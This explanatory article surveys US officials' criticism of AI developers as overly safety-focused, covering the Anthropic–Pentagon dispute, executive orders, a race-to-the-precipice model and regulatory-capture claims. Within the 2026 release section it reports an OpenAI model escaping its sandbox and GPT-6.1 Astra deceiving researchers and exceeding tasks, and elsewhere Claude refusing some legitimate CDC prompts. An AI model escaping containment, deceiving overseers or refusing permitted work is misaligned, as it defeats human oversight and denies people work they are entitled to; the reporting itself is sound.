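# US government criticism of AI developers as too concerned with safety, and the appeal to national security

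## The terms, the people and the government's powers

Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, senior US officials have accused AI companies of being too concerned with safety. Some argue that safety commitments slow the United States in a race with China. Some argue that companies warn of danger to seek regulatory capture, meaning rules that come to serve the firms they govern, usually by burdening competitors. Officials have also described safety measures as left-wing politics under another name, and have accused companies that restrict military use of their products of claiming a veto over the armed forces.

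Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and a few others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drawn most of the criticism. In February 2026 a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) led to a ban across the federal government, and litigation followed. Officials usually argue within a national-security framing, meaning that they present a question about AI as one of defence or rivalry with other states and judge it by its effect on American strength. Defenders of safety rules, including the Biden administration, have used the same framing.

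### What "safety" covers

AI safety means work and rules that aim to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, error or loss of human control. Misuse occurs when, for example, someone gets a model's help with a pathogen or a break-in. Error occurs when a model does a legitimate job badly. Loss of control occurs when a system escapes correction by the people responsible for it, for instance by deceiving them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's suit against the government, treats it as undisputed that language models can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk rises when a model acts with little supervision.

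Many speakers use the word "safety" more widely. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Joe Biden's main act on AI, had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title. Its first paragraph listed fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation alongside risks to national security, and a later passage tied AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights". The order defined the models that worried the government most as those that might help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out automated cyberattacks, or permit the "evasion of human control or oversight".

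This breadth means that people can argue about AI safety while talking about different things. An official who condemns it may be thinking of rules about bias and misinformation, while the developer who defends it is thinking of pathogens. A person can consistently hold that a chatbot should not lecture its users about race and that it should refuse to explain a nerve agent, and evidence about the first question does not help settle the second. The overlap with security adds to the confusion, because defence officials worry about weapons and hacking whatever they think of the word "safety". Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic, told an audience in June 2026 that developers have a responsibility to protect their models from exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

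### Alignment, usage policies and safety frameworks

Developers make at least three kinds of safety commitment, and public argument often runs them together.

Alignment means training a model to reliably follow the intentions and values its developer aims for. The effects of this training remain part of the model wherever it is deployed. According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the California case, Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and can change its behaviour only by training a replacement. Commercial Claude also runs with monitoring software that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. The difference has affected government users. In 2025 the commercial model refused some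 prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government on a fix.

A usage policy is a set of contract terms listing the uses a developer forbids. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the two exclusions). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called these limits purely contractual, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and does not see how the Pentagon uses the model. Such a supplier can do little about a breach except stop supplying. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations made the same point about OpenAI's Pentagon contract (Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*).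 The Pentagon prefers an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023. The rules apply only to the developer, not to its customers. Their main drawback is delay, since a developer that follows them will sometimes release a model late or with some abilities restricted.

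Different criticisms apply to different safety commitments. The complaint about losing a race applies best to safety frameworks, because they can hold back a release. A charge of political bias must be about alignment training, which shapes a model's answers, or about the filters around the model. Only a usage policy resembles a veto over the military, though it consists of a promise that the customer signed.

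### The government's levers

Federal officials who want to change a developer's behaviour have six main instruments.

- As buyers, agencies choose which models they use and on what terms, and in some circumstances they can shut a supplier out.
- Through export controls, the Commerce Department limits which technology companies may send abroad, above all the advanced chips that train AI models.
- The Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence, whether by demanding information or by requiring a company to put government orders first.
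- Testing bodies measure what models can do; the main one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that went by the name of US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.
- Executive orders direct federal agencies and take effect at once, but the next president can revoke them just as fast.
- Legislation lasts longer, and Congress can use it for preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

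The administration has also acted against state AI laws without going through Congress. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a series of executive orders meant to preempt or penalise those the White House considered burdensome.

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems on national-security grounds. Congress created this power, now section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, out of concern in 2010 that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The statute defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a national-security system. Before using the power, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available,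 and notify Congress.

A separate 2018 law also allows exclusions, after 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. Duffy found one public use of that law, in 2025, against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties. Duffy found no earlier public use of section 3252 against any company. Vincent reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) that the government typically reserves the label for foreign adversaries. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that a federal appeals court has now widened the label's reach.

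### Project Maven and Executive Order 14110

The charge that companies' ethical objections endanger American troops and help China is eight years older than the present dispute. In September 2017 Google signed a contract to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for sorting drone video. The military had far more footage than it could watch. Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, said three teams of seven people, working constantly, could get through about 15 percent of it. In April 2018 some 3,100 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the contract would lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

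Work, who had left office the previous July, replied at a conference that month, as Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reports. He said employees feared that their software might take lives, but asked, what if it saved 500 American lives? He added that Google had opened an AI centre in China, and that the Chinese military would use anything the centre produced. Heather Roff of Cambridge University objected that counting lives saved obscures a technology's second- and third-order effects. Josh Marcuse, executive director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, wanted the companies' help partly for safety. He called AI "really, really dangerous" and said the Pentagon hoped to be among its "safe practitioners".

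Serving officers also criticised technology companies. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a forum in Halifax that he had "a hard time" with companies that pursue the Chinese market and then refuse to work with the US military (Breaking Defense). He later criticised Google before a Senate committee, and then he and Trump, who was in his first term, met the company's chief executive to discuss its work in China (IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*). Most of the rhetoric of 2026 was therefore already in use, but the circumstances differed. Google withdrew from Maven entirely, whereas Anthropic offered to keep serving the Pentagon with two exclusions. The Pentagon also responded in 2018 with criticism and persuasion rather than penalties.

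Federal AI safety policy rested on security powers from the start. Biden had no new statute on AI, so he used the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Under section 4.2, the commerce secretary had to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The company had to describe its training plans, its protection of the model's weights (the numbers that determine the model's outputs), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until officials settled on a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report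 them.

Biden's order required companies to report information but did not require them to get permission before releasing a model. Trump nevertheless revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, calling the reporting requirement overly burdensome and harmful to innovation, according to CIO Dive. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some of the new order's tasks similar to those in Biden's, but the new testing is voluntary.

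### Who held which post

| Official | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Pete Hegseth | Defense secretary, also styled secretary of war | Since January 2025 |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon under secretary for research and engineering; chief technology officer | From May 2025; in post in September 2026 |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | From February 2025; in post in September 2026 |
| David Sacks | White House AI and crypto "czar" | Appointed December 2024; left March 2026 |
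| Sriram Krishnan | White House AI adviser | Until the end of June 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | The president's science and technology adviser | From March 2025 |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | January 2025 to November 2026 |
| Stephen Miller | Deputy chief of staff, then chief of staff | Chief of staff since 9 November 2026 |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | August 2025 to November 2026 |
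| Kirsten Davies | Pentagon chief information officer; acting national cyber director | Acting director since November 2026 |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence; AI "czar" | AI role since October 2026 |

Control of AI policy inside the White House changed hands several times in 2026. Sacks, a technology investor, was a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of work a year, and Bose of Reuters reported that he had used them up. He went on to co-chair the president's council of science advisers with Kratsios, according to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. Krishnan, who had shaped the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, left next (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). According to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, Wiles spent about eight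 months coordinating the departments and agencies that handle AI policy, starting around the time Sacks left.

Whisnant (2026), in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*, reported that Trump replaced Wiles with Miller days after Republicans lost control of Congress. Cairncross, whom colleagues saw as close to Wiles, played a large part in the administration's AI safety debates earlier in the year but lost influence once Clayton took the AI role (Cameron and Volz (2026), in *Top White House Cybersecurity Official Steps Down*). Miller reportedly pushed for Cairncross's departure (Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

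The Pentagon's leadership has been steadier, and its position does not always match other departments'. In September 2026 Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", but Michael said the company was still a supply chain risk (FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026)). One official's remark is therefore weak evidence of the government's position as a whole.

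### Chronology

- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **11 February 2025:** Vice President JD Vance criticises the emphasis on AI safety at a summit in Paris.
- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute as CAISI.
- **July 2025:** The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order aimed at state AI laws.
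- **9 January 2026:** Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into Pentagon contracts for AI services.
- **27 February 2026:** Trump bars federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces the supply chain risk designation.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announces a programme to use its new Mythos model for cyber defence.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs the order on voluntary testing, up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026)).
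- **27 August 2026:** The federal district court in San Francisco rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- **25 September 2026:** The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one.
- **3 November 2026:** Republicans lose control of Congress in the midterm elections.
- **20 November 2026:** The full D.C. Circuit has yet to decide on a rehearing (Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

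## The claim that safety slows the United States in a race with China

Vance gave the claim its best-known wording at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of a similar conference "a couple of years ago". He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by power plants and chip factories.

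Vance said very little about the work that AI developers call safety. The rules he blamed by name were the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms take down content, and its privacy law, the GDPR, whose compliance costs he said fell hardest on small firms. He also blamed countries that were pushing reliable power off their grids. He did not discuss tests of whether a model will help with pathogens, or a developer's decision to hold back a model. He did not name China either, but he left little doubt that he meant it when he spoke of "authoritarian regimes" that had stolen AI and exported subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. Near the end he said that safety concerns do not all "go out the window, but focus matters".

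The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported the speech as a rebuke to Europe. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a favourable commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described it as rejecting precautionary regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", in which developers need no approval in advance. Both interpretations fit the text of the speech, which did not change any rules.

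On 23 January 2025 Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told three advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's Executive Order 14110, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The White House budget office got 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers got 180 days to produce an action plan. In the order, Trump did not blame any particular safety measure for delay, and he did not mention China or a race.

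The legal notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* show that Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order three days before this order was signed. People often credit this order with the revocation, as AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* does. Trump did the same in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later order directed at state AI laws, where he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Biden's order had required reports but not permission, so revoking it probably did not bring any model's release forward by much.

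The fullest statement came in July 2025, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed it as national security adviser, wrote that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits, and that America had to win as it had won the space race. They blamed "bureaucratic red tape" in Washington and the states, and said Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a complaint about rules that Biden might have gone on to write. Vance had warned in Paris against restricting AI's development at all. The plan quotes him but narrows his warning to restriction "with onerous regulation".

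Under the plan, officials were to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hindered AI, and to revise or repeal those that did so unnecessarily. They were also to review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to check whether they rested on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

The same document called for a good deal of safety work. It assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models, working with their developers, for cyber risks and for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It proposed that federally funded research institutions use only suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen both sequences and customers, and that this be enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. It also backed research on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output) and on controlling AI systems, because unpredictable models are hard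 to use in defence or anywhere else "where lives are at stake" (AGORA's plain-text copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

None of these texts blames a developer's own safety framework. The plan calls the choice between releasing a model openly and keeping it closed "fundamentally up to the developer". Applying the argument to voluntary commitments therefore extends it, and anyone who does so has to show that the commitments slow developers down as regulation supposedly does.

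### The argument as premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. The United States is in a race with China to lead in AI.
2. The outcome of the race matters greatly for American security and prosperity.
3. Safety measures cost time.
4. The lost time does more harm than the safety measures prevent.

Officials state the premises about the race and its stakes explicitly, and the government's *AI Action Plan* web page repeats them almost word for word. When the plan came out, The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought officials were not exaggerating how intense the race was or how important it was to win.

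The premise that the delay does more harm than good gets much less attention. Vance came close to it in Paris when he warned that holding back on AI would alter "the very future of the project" that Lafayette and the American founders began, and Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 applied the preference for speed to the Pentagon. But none of the three founding texts compares a particular delay with a particular danger. Roughly, a precaution that takes *t* months and lowers the probability of some disaster by *r* is worth taking if *r* times the harm of the disaster exceeds the harm of being *t* months later. The harm of the delay depends heavily on the size of the lead, since losing one month would put a country behind if it had been two weeks ahead but not if it had been six months ahead.

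A defender of the claim can make the premise more plausible than officials usually do. If an American developer holds back a dangerous model and a Chinese developer builds an equivalent one soon afterwards, the precaution has only postponed the danger and changed who controls it. On this view, speed is also a safety measure because it gives the leading country early warning. The plan says the risks in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon possess, so a country that falls behind loses its chance to study those risks first.

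That reply works against precautions that only one side takes. It works less well against a precaution that prevents an accident in the leader's own laboratory, because a rival's later accident would not undo the harm from the leader's.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how many safety precautions the leader in an AI race can take and still win. The model is more than a decade old and is not specific to China, but it expresses the trade-off between safety and speed mathematically.

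In one model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first, so giving up 0.1 of safety helps a team as much as gaining 0.1 of capability. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

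Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team has two options.

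- It can accept defeat. The leader then succeeds with probability *s*, and the trailing team's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can cut its own safety far enough to win. Since it starts *d* behind, its safety must fall just below *s* − *d*. That is also its probability of success, so its expected payoff is just under *s* − *d*.

The trailing team gains by overtaking when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. It will therefore undercut a leader that is more careful than *d*/*e*, but has no reason to undercut one at or below that level. The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 (complete safety) if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing only its own choice.

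With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without giving its rival a reason to cut safety and win, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.3, the rival could win with safety just under 0.1, and would prefer that small chance of success to certain defeat, which is worth nothing to it at full enmity. Halving the enmity raises the leader's maximum safety level to 0.4 and cuts the risk of disaster to 60%.

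| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, doubling the lead does exactly as much good as halving the enmity. Supporters of the administration can therefore argue that America should widen its lead with chips, power stations and export controls, because a country that is comfortably ahead can be more careful, while supporters of arms control can argue that the two countries should make defeat less frightening. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and add that teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous.

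However, the model does not support the idea that a leader should drop precautions to stay ahead. A leader at *d*/*e* already wins, and going below that level only makes its own disaster more likely. The lead is a difference in capability, and cutting safety does not increase it. Vance's power plants and chip factories would raise American capability, so the model supports building them. Less "hand-wringing" would help only if American developers were being more careful than *d*/*e* allows, and officials have not tried to show that they are.

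In the paper's derivation, only the trailing team's enmity limits the leader, which is easy to miss because the paper assumes that all teams feel the same enmity. If the United States leads, the limit depends on how bad an American victory looks to Beijing. Hawks can fairly reply that Washington has little control over that, but a policy whose stated aim is "global dominance" is unlikely to make an American victory look better.

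One natural way to read *d* in a real race is as the lead divided by the time that full precautions would take. If the United States is six months ahead and full precautions would take a year, *d* is 0.5. Whether a lead of "some months" is large or small therefore depends on how long those precautions would take, and nobody has a good estimate of that for the most capable systems.

In the model, extra teams and extra information usually make the race more dangerous. Take two teams with full enmity, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows any capability, including its own, each chooses safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know both capabilities, the average lead is one third and the average chance of disaster rises to about 67%. With five teams, the chance is 80% without information and 83% with full information. The action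 plan calls for more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and the model gives at least some reason to worry about all sides watching each other's progress closely. But it does not cover the case in which only one side watches, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

The model's simplifying assumptions matter more than its exact numbers. They are that there is one race with one winner, that a disaster is equally bad for everybody, and that safety gives a team no competitive benefit. The last assumption is the doubtful one here. If interpretability research makes AI systems more useful to the military, as predicted in the action plan, some safety work adds to capability and the trade-off is milder than in the model.

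### Objections to the race premise

Comparing AI competition to the space race implies a finish line that AI may not have. Landing on the Moon was a definite event, and one country could get there first. Having "the largest AI ecosystem" is more like market share, which a country can lose and win back. If the competition goes on indefinitely, a month's delay to one model is a small loss.

The reply is that AI may start to improve itself, in which case a small lead could quickly grow into a permanent one. Some people inside the leading companies take this seriously. In a statement of policy proposals, OpenAI cites its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the potential for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. But Pachocki concluded that the prospect calls for "extreme caution". The scenario in which a few weeks could decide the race is also the one in which a loss of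 control would be hardest to reverse, so it makes delay more harmful and safety more valuable. Someone who uses it to justify speed has to explain why the harm from delay should count and the value of safety should not.

Another objection is that the United States and China are competing in several ways at once, and safety affects each differently. They compete to build the most capable model, but also to spread AI through their economies and armed forces and to supply the models that the rest of the world uses. The White House's own plan describes slow adoption, rather than a shortage of models, as the likely bottleneck to using AI's full potential, and it lists distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the causes. If that is right, some safety standards would speed up adoption, and a country that neglected them could fall behind in using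 AI in hospitals and government offices even if its models led on benchmarks.

American developers also face constant pressure from one another. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September 2026 about a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival laboratories. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to an American competitor without the United States losing anything to China. A rule that bound every American developer equally would remove much of that disadvantage. It would not remove the risk of losing ground to China, and could even increase it, because the whole American industry would slow down together. Companies' complaints about competition are therefore weak evidence about the race with China, but this does not show that a national slowdown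 would be harmless.

Some critics also worry that talk of a race brings the race about. In the model this is a rise in enmity, which reduces how careful the leader can be without risking its lead. But the alternative, cooperation, requires China to take part. Vance told the Paris audience that working with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", and anyone who believes this will not expect Beijing to honour an agreement on AI. The critics' objection therefore depends on the prospects for verifying such an agreement, which the race model leaves out.

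A lead is worth less if the rival can steal it. Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and the action plan called for data centres that could withstand the most capable state attackers. Much of this security work overlaps with safety work, because controls on who and what can reach a model's systems help both to keep spies out and to contain a misbehaving model. These measures may take time but still preserve the lead, so it is misleading to treat all safety work as a disadvantage in the race.

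### Whether safety delayed releases in 2026

Until 2026 the premise that safety costs time rested largely on assertion. That year OpenAI supplied several concrete cases.

On 18 August OpenAI announced tighter controls on its research systems, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company paused its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI was moving resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving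 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. The company set out to secure its research environments, expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning and do more alignment research.

The pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing models. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed later that month. But the company was also tightening its requirements for future training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

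On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed reports that in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* treated the decision as part of a wider effort by the company to slow the technology down.

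ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post by Altman and Greg Brockman, reports that OpenAI said its pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company has some interest in publicizing its sacrifices, especially when it is asking competitors to accept the same limits. Still, the shelved model is hard to dismiss, and officials are right at least that safety measures take time.

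How much time OpenAI lost is less clear. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited about two to six weeks beyond the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 for a new flagship model. That is a rough estimate of the delay, because OpenAI might have released GPT-6.2 at about the same time anyway, or might have had it sooner without the extra safety work. The effect of the August pause on training could also take longer to appear.

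Factors other than safety also slowed AI developers. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in the same weeks that Altman was discussing a pause, because Astra was using so much computing capacity. The government itself caused some delays elsewhere in the industry by restricting certain releases on security grounds over the summer.

It is also debatable how much of the GPT-6.1 delay should count as a cost of safety. A model that deceives its operators and exceeds its instructions is a defective product, and the defect matters most in the unsupervised work that the model was supposed to do better. A military commander would have as much reason to reject it as a safety researcher would. The claim that safety slows the United States is most persuasive when a precaution holds back a model that works, and GPT-6.1 Astra does not appear to be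 such a model.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gave the company's 17 November ranking of public models by intelligence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Officials accuse Anthropic of excessive caution more often than any other developer, so its first place is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim, in which safety commitments keep a company from the frontier.

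Anthropic might have been further ahead without its precautions. The race model also suggests that leaders have more room to take precautions than their pursuers, so careful companies could rank at the top even if every precaution slowed them down. A company's reputation for caution is only a rough measure of how much caution went into a particular model. One company's rank on one index in one month can refute the claim that safety and leadership are incompatible, but it cannot measure how much precautions slow a company down.

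China's best models were some months behind the strongest American ones in early December 2026, and the leading American laboratories also had more capable models that they had not released. Chinese developers lead, however, in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Rundown AI, in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), reported that Amazon was pitching its new Ergo model as an American alternative to Chinese ones, and that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests. China's lead in open models matters by the administration's own reasoning, because the action plan argued that such models could become global standards and so had "geostrategic value".

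The delays visible in 2026 lasted a few weeks, which is small next to a lead of some months, so they were not enough to put China ahead. They might be if they were repeated at every release. The size of the gap alone cannot show whether safety slows the United States, because the gap also reflects chips, money, talent and whatever Chinese developers manage to copy, and because nobody can observe how large it would have been had American companies taken fewer precautions. The trend would be better evidence. The claim would be considerably stronger if the gap narrowed as American safety delays grew longer while spending and access to chips held steady.

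## The claim that safety warnings serve to capture regulation

David Sacks, while he was the White House AI czar, questioned developers' motives for issuing safety warnings, which is a separate criticism from saying that safety measures slow the country down. He was provoked by a speech that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave at a conference in Berkeley and published on 13 October 2025. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and turns on the light, hoping for a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, the light shows real creatures. Clark expected the technology to go further than almost anyone predicted, and said he was "deeply afraid". He said that AI systems were developing goals that did not quite match what people wanted, that Anthropic's latest model sometimes acted as though it knew it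 was a tool, and that coding tools had begun to write parts of their own successors.

Clark's request was milder than his imagery. He wanted the public to force companies to publish data about whatever worried people, such as jobs, child safety or misaligned systems, so that a "transparency regime" would exist before a crisis came. He named no bill and did not ask for licences or limits on who may build AI. But he also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that there would surely be some crisis. This helps his critics, because a suspicious reader could take it for a plan to exploit fear, although Clark went on to argue for first asking the public what it wanted.

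Sacks replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side (Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

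Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that the company had long preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but had backed California's SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He said that the law exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. This last point is weaker than it looks, because most of the start-ups that buy Claude would not train a rival to it.

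The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Sacks repeated the accusation on his podcast. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and favour smaller competitors. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. In the argument that followed on X, Sacks warned against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers. He wrote that models would queue for approval and that the United States would handicap itself against China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

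Sacks made separate claims about Anthropic's motive, the laws' effect on competition, and who was responsible for the laws. Evidence for one does not establish the others.

### Stigler's theory and what would count as evidence

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of capture its standard form in his 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler reasoned that because the state can coerce, which no company can do, companies have reason to seek four things from it: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices.

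Established firms often value control over entry more than money. Stigler cited the quota on imported oil, which cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more. He reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. Yet refiners preferred the quota, because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer who opened a refinery. Licences work the same way. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since Congress created it in 1938.

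An industry can win such favours in a democracy because each voter loses only a small amount and has little reason to study the matter, while each company can gain a lot. Carrigan and Coglianese add in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that companies can reward politicians with campaign money, jobs and help turning out voters.

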